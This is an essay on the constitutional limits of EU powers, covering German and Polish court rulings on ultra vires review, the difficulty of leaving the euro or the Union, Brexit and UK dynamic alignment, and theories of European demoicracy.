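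The judges also held that the Basic Law forbids Germany to give the Union Kompetenz-Kompetenz, the power to decide the extent of its own powers. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009*, they called the states the permanent "masters of the Treaties" and said that transfers of power must in principle be revocable. They also said that joining a European federal state would need a direct decision by the German people. But they accepted that any international institution tends to extend its own power, even when it follows its mandate, and that Germany has to tolerate some of this. They reserved the right to intervene only when the Union clearly exceeded its powers or violated the core of the Basic Law.

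### The bond-buying ruling

Germany's Constitutional Court first found that EU institutions had exceeded their powers in a case about the European Central Bank. The bank began a new bond-buying programme in 2015 to push inflation up towards 2%, and by November 2019 it and the national central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of public-sector debt. Several Germans complained to the court that the programme went beyond monetary policy. In 2017 the court asked for the view of the EU's Court of Justice, which approved the programme in December 2018.

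On 5 May 2020 they refused to follow that answer. The Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) gives their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The states gave the ECB power over monetary policy, but kept most of economic policy for themselves.
2. Bond purchases on this scale also have large economic effects. They make borrowing cheaper for governments, cost savers money and keep failing companies in business.
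3. The ECB therefore had to weigh these effects against its inflation target, and nothing in its decisions showed that it had.
4. The Court of Justice had looked only for "manifest" errors and ignored the economic effects, so its review could not stop the ECB from gradually extending its own powers.
5. The Court of Justice had therefore exceeded its own mandate, and its judgment did not bind Germany on this point.

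Lawyers call an act beyond a body's powers *ultra vires*. The judges ruled that the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to leave the programme unless the ECB showed within three months that it had weighed the effects. They did not find that the ECB had unlawfully financed governments. They had serious doubts about how the Court of Justice had handled that question, but accepted its answer.

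The German judges were right that a limit on a body's powers means little if that body alone interprets it. But they used their strongest remedy against a failure to give reasons, which the ECB could fix by supplying documents. It did so, the Bundestag declared itself satisfied in July 2020, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds. In April 2021 the constitutional court rejected applications to enforce its ruling.

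The Commission nevertheless began proceedings against Germany on 9 June 2021 (Euronews, *Brussels begins legal action against Germany over controversial ECB ruling*, 2021). It called the ruling "a dangerous precedent" for the courts of other member states (quoted in Brussels Report, *Primacy of EU law is being undermined*, 2021). The Commission closed the case on 2 December after the German government affirmed the primacy of Union law, recognised that only the Court of Justice can review the acts of Union institutions, and promised to use all the means at its disposal to prevent another ultra vires finding.

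In *All's well that ends well*, the law professor Giegerich (2021) reads this as the German government completely disavowing the ruling. He also points out that the government has few means of restraining its constitutional court. That seems more important, because a government that controlled its judges would have been doing what the Commission was accusing Poland of. The constitutional court never withdrew its ruling, so the dispute ended without either court giving up its claim to decide where transferred powers end.

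### If every court could refuse

Three days after the German ruling, the Court of Justice restated that it alone can declare that a Union institution has broken Union law. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, added that the Court always has the final word on Union law, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*. The main argument for their position is also the argument for the primacy of Union law. If 27 national courts could each refuse to apply a rule, firms in one country would have to obey it while their competitors in another ignored it, and governments would have less reason to keep burdensome promises that others could escape. The German judges accepted much of this argument, which is why they thought refusals should be rare.

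A second argument is that a government can appoint loyal judges and then use their rulings as an excuse. Nguyen (2021) therefore supported the case against Germany in *A matter of principle*, arguing that the Commission should act against any breach of Union law, whichever state or authority commits it.

Poland shows how such an excuse can arise. In October 2015 the Polish parliament elected three judges to the Constitutional Tribunal. The Law and Justice party then came to power in an election, and in December the new parliament elected three other people to the same seats. The tribunal ruled this unconstitutional, but Poland's president swore in the second group. In December 2016 the tribunal got a new president through an irregular procedure in which eight of the fourteen judges present refused to vote.

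The Court of Justice had meanwhile begun to set standards for the independence of national judges. In July 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal rejected the Court's interim orders on the Polish judiciary, one of which required Poland to suspend a disciplinary body for judges. In October, in a case the prime minister had brought, the tribunal declared parts of the Union treaties, as the Court interpreted them, incompatible with the Polish constitution. It also ruled that Polish courts could not use Union law to examine whether other judges had been properly appointed.

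The Commission sued in 2023 and won on every point on 18 December 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Rule of law* (2025) states that no national court may decide the limits of the Union's powers on its own. A court with doubts may refer them to the Court of Justice, whose answer is binding. The Court of Justice separately found that the Polish tribunal is not an independent court, because of how the three judges and its president obtained their posts.

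The first finding would also apply to the German court, although its judges are independent. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, summarises it as a general rule that constitutional courts cannot override the primacy of Union law, either through ultra vires review or by appealing to constitutional identity. That rule seems broader than the Polish case required. The German judges consulted the Court of Justice before disagreeing with it, and their ruling created difficulties for their own government, whereas the Polish tribunal did not consult it and ruled as the prime minister had asked.

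Someone still has to decide which courts are independent and which are captured, and in this case the Court of Justice was judging a rival, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, that had denied its authority. The Court's finding that the tribunal was not independent is credible mainly because the tribunal itself had condemned the December 2015 elections of judges before the new judges took over.

The judgment did not end the dispute. Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules that Polish Constitutional Court is illegitimate* (2025) reported the tribunal's reply that the Court had wrongly assumed that European law prevails over Polish law. Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025) reported that a former Law and Justice prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation". But the party had lost power in 2023, and the new government also regarded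 the tribunal as unlawfully composed. If Poland does not comply, the Commission can ask the Court for financial penalties.

### Parliaments and expiry dates

National parliaments can object before the Union uses a power, whereas courts act afterwards. Parliaments can object on the ground of subsidiarity, a principle also found in Article 5, under which the Union should act only where states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. The principle does not apply where the Union has exclusive competence, as it does over external trade. Three times, enough parliaments have objected to make the Commission review a proposal, a step known as a "yellow card".

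Even when the Commission withdrew its right-to-strike proposal, it did not accept that the proposal had broken the principle of subsidiarity. The two proposals it kept, on a European public prosecutor and on the pay of workers sent abroad, later became law in some form. The yellow card procedure is weak because the Commission judges objections to its own proposals. The procedure also concerns whether the Union should use a power, so it is a poor way to argue that the Union lacks that power.

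Parliamentary approval works better when the government cannot vote without it. The Lisbon judgment stopped Germany from completing ratification until it passed a new law strengthening parliament's role in European decisions, which it did that September. The German government now needs parliament's consent before it can agree to replace unanimity with majority voting. It also needs a statute before it can support using Article 352, which lets the Union pursue treaty aims for which it has no specific power. Both steps require every government's agreement, so the German parliament can in effect block them for the whole Union. It cannot block the use of Article 122, the emergency clause, because the other governments can outvote Germany there.

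Under a sunset clause, a power ends on a set date unless someone renews it. This helps its opponents, who only have to wait, while its supporters have to win another vote. But when the Coal and Steel Treaty expired in 2002, no powers returned to its members, because the two industries automatically came under the general Community treaty. The sanctions on Russia's central bank also had an expiry date, until the Council froze the same money under a different article with no expiry date. A sunset clause therefore restrains an institution only if no other power can replace the one that lapses.

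### Who carries out the ruling

The German court could threaten the ECB's programme because the Union relies on national bodies to carry out much of its policy. The judges did not need authority over the ECB to order the Bundesbank, the largest national central bank, to stop taking part in the purchases. An outside judge needs similar power over the bodies that carry out the policy, as well as independence from the institution whose powers are in dispute and from the government that benefits from the ruling.

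Joseph Weiler and the Spanish lawyer Daniel Sarmiento suggested a compromise in 2020. National constitutional judges would sit with judges of the Court of Justice in a special chamber of that court and settle disputes over the Union's powers. This would give every state the same answer without leaving the decision to the Union's judges alone, though it would not guarantee that anyone obeyed it.

Poland's experience shows how much a court's power depends on officials obeying it. In December 2015 the tribunal was still independent and ruled against the new appointments, but officials let the second group of judges sit anyway. Ten years later the government and the tribunal were fighting over the tribunal's budget, and Polskie Radio reported that its judges had apparently gone unpaid for months. Giegerich similarly thinks the German constitutional court's authority extends only as far as it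 can persuade the other branches of government.

The Bundesbank never had to choose between the two courts. If the ECB had refused to explain itself, the Bundesbank would have had to break either German constitutional law or its obligations under the EU treaties, and nobody knows which it would have broken.

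## How hard it is to take powers back

A court can stop the Union from using a power it never received. It cannot help citizens who want to recover a power that their parliament did transfer, perhaps before they were born. People often call such transfers irreversible, but the word covers four different obstacles:

| Kind of irreversibility | Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | No procedure exists for going back | Leaving the euro while staying in the Union, on the usual reading of the treaties |
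| Procedural | A procedure exists, but everyone must agree | Removing a power from the treaties |
| Economic | Going back costs more than staying | A euro country whose savers fear a weaker currency |
| Practical | The skills and institutions needed to govern alone have gone | British trade negotiation in 2016 |

Governments can remove a legal obstacle to taking powers back by writing an exit clause, but the clause can't remove economic obstacles. Lost skills also take years to rebuild, even if everybody wants them back.

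### Changing the treaties

The *acquis communautaire* is the whole body of EU law and obligations, which every new member must accept. Most of it is ordinary law. Repealing a law usually takes the same procedure as passing one, so a law can stay in force after losing majority support if the Commission declines to propose its repeal.

The powers behind those laws come from the treaties. Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union lets governments amend the treaties to reduce the Union's powers, but all 27 states must ratify the change, so any one state can block the removal of a power that the other 26 want to drop. Athanassiou, a lawyer at the European Central Bank writing in his own name, calls this a "ratchet effect" in *Withdrawal and Expulsion from the EU and EMU* (2009).

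### The joint-decision trap

Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, explained why governments can stay stuck with common policies that serve them badly. He had first seen the problem in West Germany, where the federal government and the regions jointly planned and paid for projects such as new universities. His argument runs as follows:

1. Before a common policy exists, governments that fail to agree simply carry on alone. None will sign unless it expects to gain.
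2. Once the policy exists and leaving is very costly, the fallback changes. If governments fail to agree now, the common policy continues.
3. Circumstances change and the policy works less well, but a single government that still prefers it can block any replacement.
4. Common rules may also bar governments from acting alone, so they cannot fix the problem at home.
5. Majority voting would make change easier, but governments would have to give up their vetoes to get it, and each wants to keep its own.

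Scharpf's main European example was farm policy. Ministers guaranteed prices far above world levels, and the Community bought what farmers could not sell. The subsidies rose from about 6 billion ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro) in 1976, roughly three-quarters of the Community's budget, to 16.5 billion in 1984. West Germany paid much of the bill, but it had insisted on high prices to protect its farmers and had accepted the policy in exchange for a common market for its industrial exports.

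In principle, the losers from a policy could pay the winners to give it up. Suppose a policy gives one country 50 and costs nine others 10 each. The nine would save 90 by ending it, so they could pay the tenth country 50 and still be 40 better off. Scharpf thought such deals often fail because nobody can put a price on some losses, such as lost sovereignty, or predict the size of others. Governments that think they pay too much may also block a useful reform until they get a better deal on something else.

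Scharpf thought the trap could be escaped. Britain's threat to leave and the near-bankruptcy of the farm policy produced some changes in 1984. But he expected the Single European Act to change little in practice, which proved too pessimistic. Majority voting became routine, and in 1992 ministers cut guaranteed grain prices by nearly 30% and paid farmers directly instead. His theory now fits treaty changes and taxation, which still need unanimity, better than most ordinary law. Even the 1992 reform changed only how the Community supported farmers and left the power to do so in Brussels.

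### Powers that came back

The clearest case of the Union returning a power to its member states concerns genetically modified crops. Under the old rules, once the Union had approved a crop as safe, a state generally needed new evidence of risk to ban farmers from growing it. A directive adopted in March 2015 let states ban cultivation for other reasons, such as land use or farm policy. By October, 17 states and four regions in two others had used it.

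Member states can ban a crop from their fields, but this power is narrow. The Union still decides which crops are safe, and a state that bans a crop must still let in approved food made from it. Because the treaties did not change, the Union could take the power back with an ordinary law.

Between 2012 and 2014 the British government examined all the Union's powers and published 32 reports on subjects from fisheries to taxation. Witnesses criticised many individual laws, but much of the evidence favoured the existing division of powers. Ministers had decided in advance that the reports would make no recommendations, and the government never published an overall conclusion.

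In 2018, a task force set up by the Commission found no power that the Union should permanently hand back. A vice-president of the Commission chaired it, which may have influenced the finding, but its other members came from national parliaments and local and regional government.

The unanimity rule may not fully explain why few powers return, because people who look closely at one power usually want the Union to keep it. But both reviews examined the Union's work field by field, so neither tested what people thought of its powers as a whole.

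David Cameron, the British prime minister, tried to negotiate new limits on the EU's powers before the 2016 referendum. The other leaders agreed that Britain was not committed to further political integration and that national parliaments with 55% of their allotted votes could stop a proposal in the Council. The deal offered limits on new powers but returned almost none that the EU already held. It lapsed when Britain voted to leave.

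### Leaving the euro

When a country adopts the euro, governments "irrevocably" fix the rate at which the euro replaces the old currency. The treaties contain no procedure for leaving the euro. Article 50, the exit clause that the Lisbon Treaty introduced, covers only leaving the Union.

Athanassiou considered two ways to read this silence. Under the first, a country can leave the euro by leaving the Union. It could then abandon the currency without anyone's consent, which hardly fits the word "irrevocably". Under the second, a euro country needs the others' agreement to leave. It would then be less free to go than a member outside the euro, and countries would have a reason to put off adopting the currency. He found neither reading satisfactory and wanted governments to add a negotiated exit to the treaties. But he was sure that no country could leave the euro and remain in the Union.

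The Commission took a similar position in September 2011. After Germany and the Netherlands suggested that countries without strict budget discipline might have to leave the euro, it insisted that no member could, according to Phillips, in *Brussels*. But when a Greek exit seemed possible in July 2015, Duff (2015), in *How to leave the euro more or less legally*, looked for a way to let a country give up the currency and stay in the Union. The law professor Christoph Herrmann replied that governments would have to amend the euro regulation unanimously, with the departing country taking part, and Duff agreed. On their account the obstacle is procedural, and Duff doubted that anyone would block a country in such trouble.

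The economic obstacle is much harder to overcome. Suppose a Greek saver has €10,000 in the bank and learns that her government plans to replace the euro with a new drachma. She expects the drachma to lose 30% of its value, which would leave her savings worth €7,000. If she moves them to a German bank today, she keeps the full €10,000. Every other saver can make the same calculation. No bank has enough cash to pay them all at once, so the banks could collapse before the new currency existed.

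The government would therefore have to act without warning or freeze deposits first. But an open debate in parliament would give the warning, and a party that campaigned to leave the euro could start a bank run just by rising in the polls.

Debts would be a problem too. Athanassiou notes that foreign courts might not let a departing country convert its citizens' and firms' debts into the new currency. If the drachma fell by 30% against the euro, a debt that stayed in euros would take 43% more drachmas to repay.

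Countries have separated their currencies before. When Czechoslovakia split on 1 January 1993, the two new states planned to share a currency for at least six months. Slovak savers expected their own currency to be weaker and moved money to Czech banks, and the governments ended the arrangement on 8 February. They separated the currencies by sticking stamps on the old banknotes. But both governments wanted the separation, and neither had decades of contracts with foreign lenders to unwind.

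In 2007, before the eurozone crisis, Helmut Schmidt said that nobody could leave the euro without severe damage. Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, one of the currency's architects, made the same point in a joke that Guiso and colleagues quote. He compared the economic and monetary union (EMU) to the emu, an Australian bird that cannot walk backwards.

Schmidt thought the difficulty of leaving was a strength, and there is a good argument for this. If leaving were easy, investors would bet on an exit whenever a member got into trouble, and their bets could force it out. Britain and Italy left the exchange-rate system in 1992 under this kind of pressure. But the difficulty of leaving also makes it dangerous for voters to change their minds about membership.

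### Britain leaves the Union

Until 2009 it was unclear whether a state could leave the Union without the others' consent. Athanassiou thought it could not, but Article 50 now allows it. A state decides to leave under its own constitution, notifies the other members and normally has two years to negotiate terms. If the state and the other members reach no agreement and do not extend the deadline, the state leaves anyway.

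British voters chose to leave the EU on 23 June 2016, by 51.9% to 48.1%. The government gave notice in March 2017. The House of Commons rejected the withdrawal agreement three times in 2019, and the other members extended the deadline three times. Britain left on 31 January 2020 but followed most EU rules until the end of that year, four and a half years after the vote. Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods, because Britain and the EU both wanted to avoid a hard border on the island of Ireland.

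In December 2018 the Court of Justice ruled in *Wightman*, a case brought by a group of mostly Scottish politicians, that Britain could cancel its notice to leave the Union without anyone's permission as long as it had not yet left. The Commission and the Council had argued that the other governments would have to agree. The Court reasoned that nobody can force a state to leave the Union, just as nobody can force it to join.

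The ruling meant that, until it left, Britain could have chosen to stay on its old terms, including its opt-outs. The Straits Times' *UK and EU strike deals on trade and travel* points out that a return now would need the agreement of every member.

Economists measure the cost of leaving by comparing Britain with an imaginary Britain that stayed, and their results differ widely:

| Source | Estimated effect |
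|---|---|
| Patrick Minford and other pro-Brexit economists, 2016 | National income about 4% higher in the long run |
| National Institute of Economic and Social Research, 2023 | National income 2–3% lower by 2023 |
| Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster | Productivity 4% lower in the long run |
| Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2025 | National income per head 6–8% lower by 2025 |

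Most economists think leaving the EU made Britain poorer, though the pandemic and the rise in energy prices make it impossible to say precisely by how much. Britain could bear the loss partly because it had kept its own currency. The pound fell by about a tenth within days of the vote, but savers had no reason to empty their accounts, because leaving would not convert their deposits into another currency.

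Britain had also lost some of the skills it needed. The Commission had negotiated its trade deals since the 1970s, so in 2016 the civil service had few experienced trade negotiators, and the government hired its chief trade negotiator from New Zealand. Britain also set up its own chemicals register but repeatedly postponed the deadlines for firms to submit safety data. These practical obstacles made leaving slower and more expensive but did not prevent it.

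### How much British law changed

Parliament had copied EU law into British law so that thousands of rules would not lapse. The government later counted more than 6,700 such measures. In 2022 it introduced a bill that would have abolished most of them at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose individually to keep them. It dropped that plan in May 2023. The Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023, as finally passed, listed 587 measures for revocation, many already obsolete. It also ended the primacy that older EU laws still had over British ones.

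Other legislation removed or changed more rules, but many stayed the same. The environment and food department admitted in March 2026 that British food law had in many cases diverged from EU law only in "minor or minimal" ways (Defra's *UK-EU SPS Agreement*). Some of the old rules probably suited Britain, which had helped to write them. Exporters to the EU also had to meet its standards whatever British law required, so a different British rule could mean making two versions of a product.

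Britain has agreed to follow some EU rules again. At a summit on 20 November 2026, the two sides concluded agreements to remove most checks on food trade and link their carbon markets. The agreements are due to apply from 2028 (Reuters' *Britain, EU clinch food and youth deals*). If the EU changes its rules in these fields, Britain must change its own to match, a system known as dynamic alignment. Britain will be able to comment early on new rules but not vote on them (The Brussels Times' *EU-UK trade agreement welcomed by European retail group*).

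On 26 November, the government introduced a bill to carry out the agreements. Clause 3 of the UK Parliament's *European Partnership Bill* would let ministers designate EU laws, which would then apply in Britain as the Union amends them "from time to time", unless the ministers' regulations provide otherwise. Another clause sets out how to bring further treaties under the same system. The government promises that Parliament will scrutinise new rules, but the House of Lords European Affairs Committee's *Dynamic alignment* (2026) warns that this will place greater demands on Parliament. Both houses must still approve the bill.

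The agreement may also be expensive to leave. LondonLovesBusiness' *‘He hasn’t got a clue’* reports that if either side withdraws within ten years, it must pay the full cost of rebuilding the border checks. The provision is nicknamed the "Farage clause" after Nigel Farage, leader of the anti-EU party Reform UK. If the report is accurate, voters could still elect a government that wanted to end the deal, but they would have to pay for the withdrawal.

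David Frost, who negotiated Britain's trade deal with the Union, warned in 2024 that an earlier bill on product standards would let Britain slip back towards the single market "without voters noticing". The Independent's *New product safety Bill will see Labour revive EU alignment* also quotes a Labour peer, Baroness Crawley, who replied that ministers could choose when to align. Frost's charge of secrecy hardly fits the 2026 agreements, which made headlines across Europe. The government has ruled out rejoining the single market or customs union during this Parliament, according to Fakti.bg's *Burnham to Introduce EU Agreement in the UK Parliament*. But a British voter who accepts today's food rules cannot know what they will require in ten years, and her government, which had a vote on such rules before Brexit, will not have one.

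### What a lasting commitment is worth

The best argument for making powers hard to take back is that cooperation depends on it. Suppose a Slovak factory that makes parts for German cars needs twenty years to pay for itself. Few investors would build it if a new German government could close the market after the next election. Governments face the same problem with one another. If every state could take back single powers at will, each would keep only the policies that benefited it.

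The commitment binds the other members too. They can suspend some of the rights of a country that keeps breaking the rules, including its vote, but they cannot expel it. Athanassiou put the chance of expulsion close to zero, partly because it would need a treaty change that the country could veto.

The main objection is that people may be bound by a promise they didn't make. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He used mortality tables to calculate that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period. The Treaty of Rome, signed in 1957, would have expired in 1976 under this rule.

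Jefferson argued that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent" to having laws expire, because no system of government lets a majority always get its way without obstacles. His argument applies even more strongly to the European treaties, which a majority cannot repeal at all.

Madison replied that the dead leave benefits as well as burdens, and that people who enjoy the benefits may owe something in return. He also worried that property would lose value as the expiry date approached. Similarly, a firm in Europe might have hesitated to build a factory in 1974 if the factory depended on a treaty due to lapse two years later.

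Madison's reply is a good reason to make leaving slow and to let a departing country lose the benefits of cooperation. If a country leaves a market, the remaining members don't wrong it by no longer treating it as a member. But Madison's reply does not justify making a system hard to leave so that later voters will have to accept more integration, which Guiso and colleagues think some of the euro's founders did.

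Article 50 lets any generation take its country out of the EU, so it answers much of Jefferson's objection where membership as a whole is concerned. It helps much less if a voter wants her country to take back only farm policy, because she must either persuade all 27 governments or have her country leave the EU entirely. A Greek voter who wants to leave the euro faces an even harder problem, because if she starts to win the argument, her neighbours have good reason to empty their bank accounts before the vote.

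## Legitimacy in a union of several peoples

Voters who lose a national election usually accept the result because they regard the winners as members of the same people. A Dutch voter outvoted by Germans and Italians might not accept it. If Europeans are not one people, a Europe-wide majority has no obvious right to overrule a whole country, even in a fair vote. Scholars call this the no-demos thesis, from the Greek *demos* (plural *demoi*), a people able to govern itself as one body.

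### Whether Europeans are one people

Dieter Grimm, the former German constitutional judge, gave the best-known version of the thesis in *Does Europe Need a Constitution?* (1995). He argued that democracy requires much more than a parliament, including parties, associations and news media through which citizens can argue with one another between elections. These had developed within individual countries, and Europeans had no common language in which to build new ones. A stronger European Parliament would therefore take decisions away from national debates without creating a European debate to replace them.

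Switzerland, with its four languages, looks like a counterexample. Grimm answered that the Swiss had developed a common political identity long before they adopted a modern constitution.

Later evidence mostly supports his description of Europe. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig (2011), in *The Case for Demoicracy in the EU*, cite research finding that fewer than 15% of the Union's population saw themselves only or mainly as Europeans, while about 40% felt exclusively national. Those who felt European were mostly educated and well off. Seats in the European Parliament are also allocated by country. Malta has six and Germany has 96, so a Maltese vote carries about nine times the weight of a German one. According to Bellamy (2013), in *An ever closer union among the peoples of Europe*, the German Constitutional Court took this allocation as a sign that no single European people exists.

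The British political theorist Richard Bellamy argues that people can fairly decide by majority if they have roughly equal stakes in the decisions and do not split into the same blocs every time. Suppose 60 of a country's 100 voters live on the coast and 40 live inland. If coastal voters disagree among themselves, inland voters will often be on the winning side. But if the coast votes together against the interior every time, inland voters always lose, and their equal votes give them no power. The Union's four largest countries contain well over half its population, so smaller peoples have reason to fear that they would always be outvoted too.

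In 1995 Joseph Weiler attacked the German court's use of the no-demos thesis in its Maastricht judgment. He thought the court had tied democracy to a people with shared ethnicity and culture. In his view a person could belong to two peoples at once, a national one held together by history and a European one held together by civic values. This is a good criticism of the court but a weaker one of Grimm, who had said that a common identity need not rest on ethnic origin. It also leaves Grimm's practical problem unsolved, because a second identity does not give Europeans a common newspaper or party to argue in.

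Social Europe's *No Procedure Can Manufacture a European Demos* uses the thesis against current plans by Mario Draghi and Ursula von der Leyen to speed up the Union's decisions, partly by extending majority voting.

### Governing together but not as one

The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis agrees that there is no European people but denies that Europe needs one. In articles from 2003 and 2004 she described the Union as a "demoicracy", or rule by several peoples. Philippe van Parijs had used the word in 1998 for a Europe of nation-states that he wanted to leave behind. In *The Idea of European Demoicracy* (2013), Nicolaïdis defines a demoicracy as a union of peoples "who govern together but not as one".

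She thinks that defenders of national sovereignty and supporters of a European federal state both wrongly assume that democracy requires a single people. Her alternative rests mainly on non-domination and mutual recognition. Non-domination means that no large state may rule the small ones and that Brussels may not rule them all. Under mutual recognition, peoples accept one another's laws and institutions without merging them.

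A dispute over a liqueur shows how mutual recognition works. West Germany required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol, which kept out cassis, a weaker French blackcurrant liqueur. In 1979 the Court of Justice ruled that a drink lawfully sold in France could normally be sold in West Germany too. Germans did not have to change their own recipes, and no European standard for liqueur was needed. Nicolaïdis wants a similar openness between whole democracies. This is harder than buying foreign drinks, because people have to follow their neighbours' politics and treat their neighbours' citizens fairly.

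She also takes up what Weiler called constitutional tolerance, the idea that peoples accept common rules by choice and that their consent "cannot be assumed as given once and for all". On this view, the ratifications of 1957 did not give permanent consent.

The philosopher Cheneval and the political scientist Schimmelfennig turn the general idea into principles. They adapt a thought experiment by John Rawls, in which representatives choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides whom they represent. In their version, some representatives speak for individual citizens and others for whole peoples, and none of them knows whether their country is large or small. They would agree on a system that gave weight to both citizens and peoples, because anyone who might represent the Maltese people would reject a single chamber based on population, and anyone who might represent a German citizen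 would reject a single chamber with one vote per country.

Cheneval and Schimmelfennig derive seven principles this way:

1. Each people decides for itself whether to join or leave, and nobody changes the basic rules without its agreement.
2. The union does not discriminate between member peoples or their citizens.
3. Members give one another's citizens rights to enter, settle and take part in politics.
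4. Citizens and peoples have equal power over ordinary laws.
5. Common law takes priority, under a court that represents both citizens and peoples.
6. Each people may protect its language at home, and the common institutions recognise every member's official languages.
7. Economic inequalities between members should bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged people.

They find that the Union meets most of these principles fairly well. The worst failures they identify are national, such as parliaments barely supervising their own ministers.

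Under Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's principle on joining, no people should have to join or stay in the union solely because its government or parliament decided so. That would count against all six founding states, none of which held a referendum. But they also let each people keep its own constitutional procedures, including ratification by parliament. This concession makes the principle workable, though it means treating a parliament's vote as the people's consent, which critics of the treaties dispute.

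### Domination between states

Bellamy builds on the work of the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit. In *Republicanism* (1997) Pettit considered a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes, but only because the master allows it, and he has to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit concluded that freedom requires non-domination, meaning that nobody else has the power to interfere with you at will.

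States can dominate each other in this sense without using force. A small country that sells most of its exports to one neighbour may drop a law the neighbour dislikes before anyone makes a threat. Its citizens then lose some control over their own government. Bellamy adds that companies can have the same effect by threatening to move abroad.

His remedy is republican intergovernmentalism, the view that a union is legitimate when its states stay under their own citizens' control and none dominates another. He sets four conditions. Every member must be a representative democracy. The members must control the common institutions as equals, with each government acting for its own people. States must not discriminate against one another's citizens, and membership must be voluntary.

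Citizens' control over EU decisions depends on two links. An Irish minister, for example, must answer to her parliament for what she does in Brussels, or she can agree to things voters would reject. The other ministers must also treat her as an equal, because if they can ignore her, her parliament's instructions make no difference. In *A Republican Europe of States* (2019), Bellamy uses this to argue for stronger national parliaments and for letting countries integrate to different degrees, so that peoples can go on contesting agreements after they sign them.

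Bellamy is especially critical of the Court of Justice. In 2007 it ruled against Swedish trade unions that had blockaded a building site to make a Latvian company sign a collective agreement. He thinks such rulings override bargains between workers and employers that a people has reached through its own politics, and do not create a European people that could reach new ones.

### Where the two views differ

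Bellamy calls his own model a demoicracy, so the shared name hides a real disagreement. Schütze (2020), in *Models of Demoicracy*, describes it as a choice between national sovereignty, which he associates with Bellamy, and popular sovereignty, which he associates with Cheneval. It affects four practical questions:

| Question | Cheneval and Schimmelfennig | Bellamy |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes ordinary law? | Citizens through the European Parliament and peoples through the Council, with equal power | Mainly governments, which answer to national parliaments |
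| What may the Union do? | Whatever its peoples agree to by treaty | Only what benefits every member and does not need a single people behind it |
| What is Union citizenship? | A set of shared rights that is becoming a common status | An extension of national citizenship |
| Who settles the limits of its powers? | The Court of Justice and national constitutional courts together | The member states, which must keep ultimate control of common institutions |

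Cheneval and Schimmelfennig would have little reason to object to a common unemployment insurance scheme, for example, if all 27 peoples ratified it and the European Parliament shared control of the spending. Bellamy probably would object, because the scheme would move money between people who do not share a political community and could not hold one government responsible for it.

### One electorate or two foundings

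Federalists think both models give too much weight to existing peoples. When a treaty needs unanimity, about half a million Maltese have the same formal power as 83 million Germans, which is hard to defend if individuals are what matter. Federalists can also point out that states helped to create today's peoples. Official figures from 1863 suggest that about a quarter of France's population lived in communes that did not speak French. Schools, military service and railways later spread the language.

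This is good evidence that peoples are not fixed. But French schools also punished children for speaking Breton, which a European government could not decently do. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig think that Europe-wide electoral contests for power, as Follesdal and Hix propose, might worsen national conflicts before they created any common loyalty, because parties and media would still be national.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas offered a compromise in *The Crisis of the European Union* (2012). He imagined each person helping to found the Union in two roles, as a future European citizen and as a member of a national people. A Dane, for instance, wants fair laws for all Europeans but also wants Denmark to survive to guarantee the freedoms Danes have already won. Neither role outranks the other, so Habermas wanted the Parliament and the Council to have equal power.

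Habermas's view sounds very close to Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's, but they give citizens an equal share only in ordinary lawmaking and leave the founding to the peoples. Their account fits the history better, since countries ratified the treaties one by one. Habermas's second founding is therefore a way to judge the Union's institutions, not consent that anyone gave.

Habermas hoped that a shared commitment to civil and political rights could unite Europeans who lack a common nationality. Bellamy raises a different objection, that anyone who takes those rights seriously should let each people put them into practice in its own way.

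### Whether demoicracy can last

Nicolaïdis concedes that a demoicracy may be "an unstable and temporary equilibrium". In a crisis, some people call for a central government and others for a return to national control, and few defend the arrangement in between. The political theorist Miriam Ronzoni goes further in *The European Union as a demoicracy* (2017). She accepts that demoicracy has distinctive values but argues that it is not a third kind of institution. She expects it to lead to a form of either intergovernmentalism or federalism, depending on what it takes to protect peoples from domination.

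Ronzoni seems right about any single decision, since a people either can be outvoted or cannot. But a union can require unanimity for treaties and majorities for ordinary laws, as the European Union has done for decades. Who decides which rule applies to which matters is more important than whether this mixture is called a third way or a compromise. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig want common and national courts to share that decision, and they think a union would probably no longer be a demoicracy if either set of courts gained the final say.

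A more practical objection is that unanimity lets one state dominate the rest. Schütze notes that Locke and Rousseau required unanimous consent only for the original agreement that creates a people, and expected the majority to rule after that. Rousseau blamed anarchy in Poland partly on a rule that let a single deputy block the whole parliament. Schütze prefers what he calls republican federalism, in which decisions require two majorities.

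Demoicrats can reply that a veto over a new treaty leaves the other states' existing arrangements unchanged. Those states can also go ahead separately, which Cheneval and Schimmelfennig recommend when a veto becomes intolerable. In 2012, after Britain refused to amend the Union's treaties, 25 governments signed the fiscal compact on national budgets as a separate agreement. But Bellamy criticises this use of a treaty outside the Union because it bypassed the procedures that protect weaker members. Avoiding one state's veto in this way can therefore let strong states dominate weak ones.

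The reply also fails when a common measure, such as sanctions, needs regular renewal. One government can then end a policy that all the others want to keep, or demand favours in return for its vote.

Minorities inside states raise a different problem. Catalonia has about eight million inhabitants, more than Denmark, but only Denmark has a vote in the Council. Scots voted by 62% to 38% to stay in the Union in 2016 but had to leave with the rest of the United Kingdom. If it is wrong for one people to dominate another, it is hard to see why it should be acceptable when both live in the same state.

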